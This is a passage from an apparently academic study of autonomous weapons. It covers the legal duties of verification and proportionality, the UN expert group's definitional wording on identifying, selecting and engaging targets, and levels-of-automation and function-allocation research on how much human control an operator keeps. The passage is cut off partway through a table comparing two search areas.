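Both columns assign the same components to humans and the same ones to machines, but Sari thinks the SPICE-250 takes on a larger share of the duty than the Harpy. The Harpy recognises a radar by its emissions, the feature that defines the category people approved. It attacks as soon as it has a match, and aborts if the radar stops emitting. The SPICE-250 relies on visual features that only tend to accompany military vehicles, much as snow accompanied wolves in the earlier example. It also has to keep tracking the right object between detection and impact. If it adjusted its own target profiles as it learned, it would begin to change the legal category as well as apply it. A list of who performs which function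 doesn't show these differences, which affect how much judgment the machine exercises.

In the munition example, the operator confirms the specific truck and can consider whether attacking it is lawful, but the machine gathers most of the information and makes the first assessment of it. This is consistent with P1 if gathering information is only a technical task. On Sari's analysis, gathering information is also part of the legal duty, so it is harder to claim that it involves none of the judgment.

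Other legal duties depend on knowing the specific target. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can compare the two without knowing what the weapon will hit and what is around it. Sari sees three ways to comply when a weapon finds its target after launch. The weapon could return the decision to a person along with the necessary information, assess proportionality itself, or break off whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk. Sari considers current systems incapable of assessing proportionality, and expects that breaking off whenever there might be a risk would rule out many useful attacks.

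The first option is in effect the munition with an approval button. Sari's shorter article calls it "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack, but the longer paper calls it only suboptimal. The objection is stronger for a weapon that has only seconds to react than for one that can circle while its operator looks at the truck.

### Whether machines can make legal determinations

In a 2026 position paper that Sari discusses at length, the ICRC takes a firmer view. It accepts that machines can perform technical tasks, but holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". The status of a person or object often depends on context and values that a general target profile can't capture.

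An autonomous weapon selects its targets after someone activates it, so the ICRC concludes that people must make their assessments before activation. When activating the weapon, the user must be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time during its operation, would be lawful. Nobody could foresee that much for a weapon without constraints, so the ICRC wants strict limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the situations of use. In a working paper for the expert group's final session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature, meaning objects such as tanks that are inherently military. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed would not qualify.

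Sari raises three objections to the ICRC's position. The first is that legal determinations don't separate cleanly from technical tasks. A machine that collects sensor data and matches it to a profile is gathering information and assessing its reliability, both of which the duty of verification requires. The ICRC might answer that the machine only applies a legal decision people have already made. That answer is fairly good for the Harpy, because the signal it matches defines the target. It is less convincing for the SPICE-250, which matches visual features that are only a substitute for what matters legally.

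Sari's second objection, about timing, is harder to answer. The duty concerns the specific object the weapon will attack, but when the weapon is activated, there is no such object yet for a person to classify. Limits on area and duration may make a mistaken match less likely, but they don't let anyone examine an object the weapon hasn't found yet.

The third objection is that the ICRC's position conflicts with its own principles. The ICRC rejects classifying objects as military in advance because this "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". It also says that attackers must keep gathering and analysing information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the attack begins at activation, as the ICRC maintains, this work must continue after activation, and in a weapon that selects its own targets only the machine can do it.

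Sari thinks the ICRC's claim implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept this implication, but the ICRC does not, since it proposes to ban some of these weapons and restrict the others. Sari would instead drop the claim, because Article 57 puts a duty on people without specifying that they must perform every part of it themselves. If a person can feasibly verify a target better than a machine, the duty to do everything feasible generally requires involving that person. A sufficiently capable machine may perform all four components when the military disadvantage of involving a person would far outweigh the added protection.

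Damian Copeland, another lawyer whom Sari cites, disagrees with this reading and argues that words such as "doubt" in the treaty clearly presuppose human thought. Sari replies that a machine implements the rule on doubt if it holds fire whenever its confidence score is too low. That may produce the result the rule requires, but only if the score reflects the kinds of doubt a person would have had. A score for how closely an object resembles a truck may be a poor indication of whether the truck is carrying wounded people.

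The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", but this wording doesn't resolve the dispute. In Sari's view, it should mean that a person is accountable for the assessment, while the ICRC's approach implies that a person must make it.

Divided autonomy avoids the timing problem because the munition's operator decides after the weapon has found the truck. Its defenders can therefore cite Sari's second objection as a reason to keep a person at the end. But the rest of Sari's analysis does not support P1. If the law allows machines to perform any component they can perform well enough, it reserves no fixed set of functions for people, and the claim that some judgment "must" stay human has to rest more on moral reasons, such as the objection from human dignity.

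### "And" or "or"

Definitions of autonomous weapons also have to settle which functions count, and whether they join those functions with "and" or "or" can make a large difference. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, uses "select and engage". It treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it only to engage "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. US Senate bills from 2026 used two kinds of wording, "select and engage" and "identify, select, or engage". The United Nations expert group has tried several versions.

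If a definition joins the functions with "and", it covers a weapon only when a machine performs all of them, so a weapon is excluded if a person performs even one. A single automated function is enough if the definition uses "or". The table compares three weapons, assuming that the operator's approval of the truck counts as selecting it and that steering the final dive counts as engaging. The missile in the last column flies to coordinates chosen by a person and does not search for anything.

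| Wording | Harpy | Munition that needs approval | Missile sent to a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "select and engage" | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| "identify, select, and engage" | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| "identify and/or select, and engage" | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| "identify, select, or engage" | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The widest wording could apply to missiles that armed forces have used for decades, unless another clause exempts them. At the expert group's first session of 2025, some delegations preferred "and" for this reason, while others wanted "and/or" to close loopholes. Supporters of "and" cited the group's 2019 report as a precedent, but Sari points out that the report uses "or".

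Whether "and" or "or" is better depends partly on what the rule demands. A ban worded with "or" would be drastic, but a requirement to test weapons and train their operators could reasonably apply to the much longer list of weapons that "or" covers, including the munition with an approval button.

Critics of the "and" in "select and engage" worry about the operator who approves everything the machine proposes. If that approval counts as selection, a nominal human role is enough to take the weapon outside the definition. Sari takes the concern seriously but thinks "or" is the wrong remedy. Sari would return to "select and engage" and define selection broadly, to include identification and all the intermediate choices, so that a person's token contribution to one step would no longer be enough to exclude the weapon. This would help with a person who only draws up the target profile. It is less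 clear whether it would help with the operator who approves everything, because Sari also wants to exclude weapons whose specific target people have determined, and someone would still have to decide whether reflexive approval counts as determining the target.

### The removal and return of "identify"

The expert group changed its list of functions repeatedly between 2024 and 2026. In August 2024 the list was "identify, select and engage", and in November it was "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the Chair removed "identify" on the grounds that selecting a target normally presupposes identifying it. Some delegations welcomed the shorter text. Others insisted that identifying and selecting were separate stages, and feared that the new wording would blur the difference between autonomous weapons and other weapons.

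The ICRC then proposed bringing "identify" back, although it had treated identification as part of selection ten years earlier. Its proposal defined identification as scanning an environment and matching a person or object to a target profile. The December 2025 draft restored the word but left out the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil-society record of the talks, notes that the Chair also added a subparagraph under which a weapon counts as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

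The draft needed the subparagraph because it joined the functions with "and". People always do some of the identifying, if only by deciding what the weapon should look for. Without the clarification, a government could have argued that a weapon fell outside the definition because a person did part of the identifying.

Delegates used "identify" in five senses, by Sari's count, which made it harder to settle where the function belongs. Applied to the truck, it could mean noticing an object in the field, matching the object to a profile of military trucks, recognising it as the particular truck someone had chosen earlier, drawing up the profile before launch, or classifying the truck as a lawful target. People draw up the profile, and machines can notice the object. The ICRC and Sari disagree about the legal classification. Listing "identify" in a rule without specifying the sense does not settle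 P1's boundary.

### Functions spread over several machines

A definition also has to specify whether one machine must perform all the functions. Article 36, a British organisation, has worried about functions spread over several units. One drone might search the field, a computer elsewhere might pick the truck, and a second drone might attack it. No single machine would have identified, selected and engaged the target, yet the truck would be destroyed without a person deciding to attack it.

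The group's drafts dealt with this by describing a combination of weapons and components. By June 2026 the drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari interprets to mean that the weapon needs them to operate. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not be part of the weapon.

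At the final session the group replaced this phrase with wording about components that operate together. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Israel thought the change addressed concerns that the older phrase was ambiguous and potentially broad. South Africa also welcomed the change, because it took account of functions that a weapon performs as part of a larger set of systems.

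The Chair maintained that the meaning was the same, but Sari thinks the new phrase covers more, since parts of a network can operate together without anyone having designed them as one weapon. The network might also use a different sensor or computer for each attack, so nobody could say in advance exactly what the weapon consisted of. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon, just because it could feed information to one.

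The wider reading fits better with the idea that functions matter more than machines. If moving the search software from the munition to a computer on the ground took the weapon outside the rule, the definition would depend on where the software runs. But the wider reading makes it harder to identify the one person who is supposed to hold the critical functions, because the operator of the attacking drone may know nothing about the sensor that first reported the truck.

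### Norway's hard cases

The June 2026 draft did not count a system as autonomous when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets". On 1 September, Norway's delegate used several cases to explain how Norway understood this exception after the Chair's explanations and talks with other delegations.

In the simplest case, the operator chooses one enemy vehicle, identified by its licence plate. The weapon may need to find and recognise the vehicle, but it is outside the definition because a person chose the target.

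Another operator orders an attack on a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road, without anyone singling out individual tanks. Norway regarded the convoy as a specific group because the tanks are together in space and time, so it placed this weapon outside the definition too. The weapon can choose which tank to hit first, but a person has decided to attack the convoy.

The last case involves three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield. The operator has individually determined each of them as a target, but Norway still placed the weapon inside the definition because the three are neither a single target nor a group with a common identity.

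This result is odd if the purpose of the exception is to recognise human choice, because the operator has made a more specific choice about A, B and C than about any tank in the convoy. On Sari's analysis, people could verify all three before launch, and three separate weapons sent against them would each qualify for the exception. Norway's reading may still have a practical basis, since a weapon that travels between distant places encounters different surroundings at each one, and the operator may know much less about the third place by the time the weapon arrives. But this concern is about how old the operator's information is, and it would apply equally to a single target that the weapon takes hours to reach.

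The United Nations transcript shows that, just before the group adopted its report, the Chair recorded a somewhat different understanding of a specific group of targets. It is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the system decides what to attack. The Chair didn't mention a requirement that the targets be close together. On this understanding, a government could argue that A, B and C form a specific group because the operator put them on a list, but "any enemy combatant in this area" plainly would not qualify.

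Norway also wanted the exception to depend on the circumstances of the engagement, an idea Brazil had raised and the United Kingdom had reworded. Israel objected that what mattered was who determined the target, and that a person who had done so had already made the critical judgment. Singapore noted that an operator can anticipate circumstances but can't determine them, since the weather or the enemy may change them. China warned that a condition about the exact moment of engagement would cover many weapons that aren't autonomous, because targets have set off passive weapons at unpredictable times since the First World War.

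Suppose the munition's operator approves the truck as a target, and the truck then drives into a crowded market before the munition reaches it. Under Israel's reading, a person has made the decision, so the weapon is outside the definition. Under Norway's reading, the operator would also have had to make a decision about the conditions of the attack. Norway's reading is closer to the duty of verification, which continues until the attack. It implies that the decision to use force includes more than choosing the target.

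### The final report and the review conference

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other equipment which, "operating together", are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The system must be able to do so without intervention by a human operator and in a way that results in loss of life. The group kept all three functions and joined them with "and".

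The word "capable" matters. The Chair explained that the characterization depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on its intended purpose or primary function. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon instead depends on what the weapon is intended to do. A munition with an approval mode and a fully autonomous mode would have the capability described in paragraph 25 even if its crew always used the approval mode. Anyone arguing that it falls outside the characterization would have to rely on the exception for targets that people have determined. A munition that could not attack without approval would fall outside the characterization without needing that exception, unless another component could supply the approval automatically.

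Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The November review conference did not start those negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) says that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that in the early hours of 21 November states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

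## Scales that grade the automation of each function

The expert group's characterization treats each function as performed by either a person or a machine. Engineers have used finer gradings since the 1970s, which can describe how much of each function is automated in a weapon. A grade might also seem to offer a way to test P3 from the design alone, by showing whether the munition's operator still decides.

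### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the best-known scale for underwater machines that people operate from a distance. Thomas Sheridan restated it in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, and most later writers use that version:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
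2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
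10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The levels in the middle matter most for weapons. At level 5, the munition shows the operator the truck and waits for approval. If the operator is distracted or jamming cuts the link, it does not attack. At level 6, the munition notifies the operator and attacks unless the operator stops it in time, so the same distraction leads to an attack. At level 7, it destroys the truck and then reports the strike.

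Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns after the system acts. An operator who learns that an undersea arm has picked up the wrong object can correct the mistake. Nobody can reverse a strike, so the four levels are nearly equivalent for the choice of a target.

The scale also combines choosing an action with carrying it out. The person carries out the action up to level 4, and the machine does from level 5. If the munition's operator finds the truck on live video without any help and then leaves the dive to the autopilot, no single level describes both the operator's unaided choice and the automated dive.

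### Grading four stages separately

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system receives a profile of four grades. This makes divided autonomy easy to describe, because the grades can be high for three stages and lower for the one where a person decides.

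The ten levels mainly fit the third stage, choosing an action. The 2000 paper describes low and high automation more loosely for the other stages. When acquiring information, for example, a machine with little automation may only point a sensor. With more automation it sorts or highlights the incoming data, and with still more it filters the data. A munition that highlights vehicles by drawing boxes around them on live video leaves the original data visible, but one that filters by sending only the pictures it has flagged may not.

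*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), a talk given at NASA, illustrates the scheme with a cockpit aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. When little of the assessment is automated, the aid shows all nearby aircraft. When much of it is automated, the aid shows only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. Automation of the decision is graded separately, from offering the pilot possible manoeuvres to ordering a climb.

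The munition's profile for attacking the truck looks like this:

| Stage | What the machine does | What the operator does | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Searches the area and sends only flagged pictures | Marks the area before launch | High |
| Analysing it | Matches objects to stored examples and labels one a truck | Looks at the result | High |
| Choosing an action | Proposes a strike and waits | Approves or refuses | Level 5 |
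| Carrying it out | Tracks the truck and steers the dive | Can abort | High |

Navigation needs a separate profile. The aircraft does not wait for approval of each turn, so its choice of course is closer to level 7.

Even with four stages, some of the grading is debatable. Showing the pilot one threatening aircraft counts as analysis, because the pilot still has several manoeuvres to choose from. The munition's operator has only one possible action, so showing the operator a single truck comes close to recommending a strike on it. The software's filtering is then partly analysis and partly choice.

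### A scale for weapons

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapted the engineers' work to the choice of targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini based their L1 to L5 on its five levels, and the two scales are nearly the same, except that Sharkey's level 4 gives the person only a limited time to veto.

Sharkey is stricter than Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would permit a person to approve a machine's choice in some circumstances. Sharkey rejects level 3 outright because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequate checking. People under pressure rely on fast, automatic reasoning, which in Sharkey's account suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. They may see people loading rakes onto a truck and mistake the rakes for rifles. Level 4 has the further fault that the attack goes ahead by default, which Sharkey thinks undermines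 the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

Sharkey attaches conditions to the grades at the human end of the scale. Level 1, where a person chooses the target, is ideal only because Sharkey builds into it the demanding conditions that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired, set in 2014. Level 2, where a person chooses from a program's list, is acceptable if the operator really deliberates. A ranked list makes this harder, since a hurried operator may just take the top entry. These conditions concern what the person knows and has time to do, and someone has to check them separately from who performs which task.

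### Two weapons with the same profile

Two versions of the munition could have the same aircraft and search software. One might show the operator live video of the truck and allow three minutes for an answer. The other might send the words "military truck" with a location and allow ten seconds. Both would break off the attack if the operator did not answer.

The two have the same profile. Each searches, filters and labels by itself, waits for approval, and then flies its own dive. Both are at level 5 on the older scale and level 3 on Sharkey's.

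The first operator might refuse after seeing, over three minutes of video, two people carry a stretcher to the truck. The second cannot learn about the stretcher and could refuse only on a hunch. By Horowitz and Scharre's standard of an informed decision, only the first is likely to be in control.

Both versions should get the same grade for analysis, because the machine does the same work in each. The video in the first version lets the operator check that work, but it doesn't take any task away from the software. Wickens also distinguishes how much the operator can see of the machine's work from how much of the work is automated, using "transparency" for displays that explain what the automation is doing or show the raw data behind it.

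Wickens reports experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati that show how much this can matter. The 48 participants, all with experience of air traffic control, used a program that recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart, and they could accept or reject its advice. Half of them also had a side-view display of the aircraft's altitudes. After a run of good advice, the program recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft into conflict with another. The bad advice harmed performance much less among participants with the display, although everyone had the same program and the same power to reject its advice. Those with the display also correctly answered more questions about the state of the airspace.

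Directing air traffic is different from approving a strike, and the experiments did not test a ten-second limit. But they show that people with the same authority over the same automation can differ greatly in how well they catch its mistakes.

The ten levels mention a time limit only at level 6, where the machine acts when time runs out. A time limit at level 5 would be safer for the people in the truck, because the machine does not attack if the operator doesn't respond. But it may still push the operator towards approval, since hesitating means losing the target.

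Sharkey would reject both weapons. That avoids the problem of giving them the same grade, but it seems too strict for the first version, whose operator has much of what Sharkey wants at level 1. Rejecting that version would be justified if automation bias persisted even with good video and plenty of time, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Dependence between stages and changes during a mission

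A profile grades each stage separately, although each one works on what the previous one produced. Suppose 20 vehicles are in the munition's area and the software flags one. The operator can refuse that one but knows nothing about the other 19. If engineers loosen the software's matching threshold, the operator may see five flagged vehicles, some of them civilian. All four grades stay the same, because the machine still filters and the operator still approves or refuses, but the operator now has more chances to approve a strike on the wrong vehicle.

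Setting the threshold also requires a value judgment. A stricter threshold misses more military trucks but flags fewer ambulances. Whoever sets it weighs these errors against each other before the operator sees anything, yet in the profile this choice falls under "analysis", which makes it look like a technical matter.

Profiles also change during a flight. On the way to the area, the operator may have nothing to approve. During the search, the operator might switch from flagged pictures to live video, which lowers the automation of the first stage. Once the dive begins, the operator can only abort, and even that becomes impossible if the link fails. Dividing the flight into four phases would require 16 grades for the attack alone, and navigation would need its own set.

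Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes an American aviation report on several airlines that had written levels of automation into their rules for pilots. Pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids independently and in many combinations. After some experience, the airlines concluded that their rules assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist" and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

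### Why the grades cannot be averaged

Averaging the grades into one score for control isn't a valid way to compare weapons, because the numbers on the scale show only an order. Level 6 is more automated than level 5, and level 8 more than level 7, but the two steps may not be equal in size.

When the levels of a weapon's functions are averaged, which of two weapons looks more automated can depend on how the levels are numbered. For example, weapon X sets its own course and reports it only if asked (level 8), but lists every vehicle for a person to choose a target from (level 2). Weapon Y proposes a course for approval (level 5) and attacks its chosen target unless someone vetoes the attack in time (level 6). X averages 5 and Y averages 5.5, so Y looks more automated. If the top three levels were renumbered as 18, 19 and 20, their order would not change, so the new numbers would be as good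 as the old ones. But X would then average 10 while Y stayed at 5.5, so X would look more automated.

Even if the steps on the scale were equal, the average would be a poor measure of human control. A weapon with fully automatic navigation and a fully manual choice of target would score (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5, the same as a weapon that a person steers by hand while a program decides whom to attack. In the average, control over the steering makes up for the lack of control over the killing, which contradicts P1. Anyone who gave the functions different weights would have to decide how much each matters morally, which the scale does not measure.

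A weapon that is at least as automated as another at every stage, and more automated at one or more, is the more automated weapon however the levels are numbered. If each weapon is more automated at a different stage, their profiles alone are not enough to rank them.

### Criticism of levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and judged them "not particularly helpful" to designers. It complained that developers tried to move up the levels by building more sophisticated machine functions without asking how the operator and the machine would work together, and that the resulting systems performed badly in unexpected situations. Operating the Predator drone, for example, took 30 per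 cent more analysts to sort through the data it collected, and only 5 per cent of those data reached soldiers on foot.

According to the board, Sheridan meant the levels as a vocabulary for describing the state of an interaction at a given moment. Developers misread them as implying that a vehicle has one level for a whole mission, when it can be at several at once. The board wanted designers to assign each mental task explicitly to a person or a computer, and to expect the assignment to change with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person involved. For the munition, this would distinguish the commander who authorises the flight, the team leader who plans it and the operator who answers the request, any of whom could be "the human" in a profile.

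The board's criticism applies mainly to calling a whole weapon "level 5", and less to dividing autonomy among its subsystems. Grading each function separately in each phase would address much of it. The board thought the armed forces used too little autonomy, and its replacement for levels still assigns tasks to people and machines.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and colleagues argue that a given level of automation doesn't mean the same thing in every function, because the functions differ too much in kind. They add that a higher level is not necessarily better or more advanced. Their deeper objection is that tasks depend on one another, so a list of who does what leaves out how the person and the machine have to coordinate.

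Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single line from human control to full automation makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. Surgical robots, for instance, are highly automated and also let surgeons cut more precisely. Shneiderman therefore plots control and automation on separate axes. Land mines are low on both, while defensive weapons that must react at once are high on automation and low on control. The two versions of the munition would rank equally on automation, but the video version would rank higher on control. The chart describes this difference well, but someone must judge how much control each operator has before placing the weapons on it.

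Shneiderman also thinks the four stages still imply that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to the 2000 paper, which judges a design first by how well people perform with it, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of errors. The critics don't agree on a remedy, since Shneiderman rejects Johnson's idea of computers as teammates.

### Levels as a tool for prediction

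Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the scheme as a way to predict human performance. Wickens combines stages and levels into a "degree of automation", which rises when a machine takes over a later stage or does more of the work within one. A higher degree should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails, because people have lost track of the situation. A designer could therefore expect operators to perform worse after a software error if a munition recommends a strike as well as highlighting vehicles than if it only highlights them.

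A 2014 review of experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues supports this pattern, though Wickens acknowledges that the link between more automation and poorer awareness was weak. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions of Wickens's model may be useful for simple tasks, but doubt that they hold in complex work. Only four of the review's 18 studies used participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning added to these four a study of their own, with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. Routine performance improved with automation in one of the five studies, worsened in one and showed no clear trend in three. The nuclear operators' awareness of the situation rose with automation, whereas Wickens's model predicts that it falls.

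Five studies are too few to refute the model, but they are a reason not to rely on it for soldiers in combat. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes Sheridan, who argues that making a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective" and expects design to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error.

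Wickens's defence also does not solve the two-weapon problem. The label version and the video version have the same degree of automation, so degree alone would lead us to expect the same trouble for both when the software fails. By Wickens's own account, the air traffic experiments showed that degree alone does not predict the trouble, so Wickens treats transparency as a separate factor.

Profiles are more useful for ruling out human control than for confirming it. If a munition chooses its targets at level 7 or above, nobody can refuse a particular strike, however good the video is, so any human control has to come from decisions made before launch. Level 5 establishes that the operator has the power to refuse, but P3 also requires information and time. To check those, testers have to show operators some ambulances among the trucks on the actual screen and count how many strikes they refuse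 in the time the weapon allows.

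## Whether functions can be assigned separately

A test with ambulances and trucks measures how well the munition's operator judges pictures the testers chose. In use, the flight path and search software determine which pictures the operator gets. If P2 is true, this difference doesn't matter, because the functions that involve judgment can be separated from the rest. Engineers have argued about a similar assumption since the 1950s in work on function allocation, or deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines.

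### Fitts's list

The oldest well-known method of assigning functions compares people and machines one ability at a time. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) was written by ten psychologists for American aviation planners. It listed six things that people did better: detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience, exercising judgment, and reasoning from particular cases to general principles. Machines were better at fast and powerful responses, routine work, calculation, storing information briefly, and doing several things at once. The list was later called MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (*The ironies of human factors*, 2025).

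The list seems to support dividing the munition's work, since holding a course for hours is routine and deciding whether to destroy a truck takes judgment. The search fits less well, because Fitts gave pattern recognition to people, who can recognize their own car in any light and however dusty it is. Software now does some of this work, though the report did warn that nobody could foresee what machines would be built to do. But if each task goes to whoever does it better, the decision to attack would also go to a machine once it became good enough. Engineers normally divide tasks when complete automation is unnecessary or unachievable, according to *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*. Designers who leave the final step of an attack to a person may be able to automate it but think they shouldn't, and a list of abilities gives no reason for that choice.

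*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* defends the list, arguing that it meets six criteria for a good scientific theory, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. But knowing who does each task better isn't enough if a task changes when someone else takes over the others, and the 1951 report contains evidence that it does. The report says that a person can't make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand, and it recommends making decisions near the point where the information originates. The munition's operator receives a picture after the aircraft has searched alone for an hour, so the operator has no earlier understanding of the situation and isn't near the source of the information.

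### What changes when a machine takes over a task

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, call such methods "substitution-based" because they treat a machine as a replacement for a worker in an otherwise unchanged system. They argue that automation changes the work itself, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. Once the software searches the field, for example, the operator has to judge whether a flag is credible, learn what the software tends to confuse, and decide when to distrust it. A list of the original tasks would not include these, because they did not exist when a person searched by eye. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites them in asking designers to consider ethics and cooperation as well as "who does what".

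Splitting off a task can also hide part of what people were doing. Schraagen gives the example of a driver who has the right of way but waits because a cyclist is approaching fast and avoiding eye contact. An engineer who defines driving as detecting objects and steering around them leaves out reading other people's intentions. The same may be true of flying a search. A person flying the munition by hand might notice the road filling with families on their way to a market, although nobody had listed noticing such things as part of navigation.

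*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested what happens to the other tasks when a machine takes over one. Twelve pilots flew a simulator in which they followed a path, corrected faults shown by lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and each shape needed a different weapon. Hancock automated only the targeting. In one condition the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In another, the computer also released the weapon.

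The pilots followed the path most accurately when targeting was fully automatic and least accurately when they did everything by hand. They responded to the gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they released the weapon themselves, and in 3.81 seconds when the computer released it. Neither the path nor the gauges had changed, so automating one function affected how the pilots performed two others.

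This is evidence against the word "untouched" in P2, but it only slightly weakens the case for divided autonomy. Flying improved, as designers hope it will when they reduce an operator's workload. In addition, the effect was of targeting on flying, whereas P2 is about automated flying and searching affecting the decision to attack. Pilots made almost no mistakes with the targets, which appeared about once a minute and had simple shapes, so the experiment couldn't show whether automation makes that decision worse. Hancock took the results as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot, mainly because of the faster responses to the gauges, although flying was most accurate under full automation.

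### Authority and responsibility

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, reviewed the problems that researchers had found in divided work and derived five requirements:

1. Each person or machine must be capable of every function it receives.
2. Each must be capable of performing all its functions together in realistic conditions.
3. The coordination that the division creates must be manageable.
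4. The division must suit the way the work changes over time.
5. Designers must choose the division deliberately, preferably before they build the technology.

Fitts's method addresses only the first requirement. The munition's operator may be able to assess one truck in a minute but still fail the second requirement if several of the ten munitions they supervise need approval in the same minute. Feigh and Pritchett point out that automation usually lowers the average workload but can create sudden peaks, often when conditions are abnormal.

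The example given for the fourth requirement is an aircraft in which the pilot controls the pitch of the nose and an automatic throttle controls the engines. The two functions have separate controls but remain physically connected, because a change of speed also changes the pitch. The pilot therefore has to compensate for what the throttle does.

The mismatch between authority and responsibility matters most for weapons. A machine has authority over a function when it is assigned to carry it out, and a person is responsible when others will hold them accountable for the result. The munition has authority over the flight, the search and the dive, while its operator and their commander remain responsible for whom the strike kills. They therefore have to monitor work that the machine does. If they don't know enough to monitor it well, they have to trust the machine without good grounds, and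 people in that position often trust it too much or too little. Others then call the result human error, although it came from how designers divided the work. Feigh and Pritchett add that automation with a low grade can still in effect determine what a person does if that person is too busy or too poorly informed to judge its advice.

*Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) estimated how much extra work a mismatch between authority and responsibility creates. The study simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's airport and combined five ways of dividing authority between flight crews and a controller with five ways of dividing responsibility. Whenever one party performed a task for which another was responsible, the program added a monitoring task. The total demands on each party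 depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority. The tasks themselves required the most information exchange when the crews and the controller shared them about equally, because each side then needed values that the other had set.

The simulation assumed the extra monitoring, so its appearance in the results is not evidence that it would occur in practice. The simulated crews and controller also acted immediately and never made mistakes. The results are therefore more useful as a count of the work people would have to do than as evidence that they could do it. For the munition, they suggest that automating the search relieves the operator of less work than it seems to. An operator who remains responsible for the target still has to check the search, without having seen the ground.

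An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) adapts Feigh and Pritchett's review to teams of people and autonomous weapons. It calls for research into which allocations of functions could uphold the laws of war.

### The same targeting in two areas

Navigation can affect an attack decision even if every subsystem works normally. In an example with invented numbers, a munition searches an area with 200 vehicles, 20 of them military. Its software flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. The operator sees a picture of each flagged vehicle and approves strikes on 95 per cent of those that are military and 30 per cent of those that are civilian.

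The navigation system then moves the search to a second area, as its instructions allow. This area also has 200 vehicles, but only 5 are military. The software and the operator perform exactly as before. The table gives averages over many such searches, so some vehicle counts are fractions.

| | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 20 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 180 | 195 |
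| Correct alerts | 18 | 4.5 |
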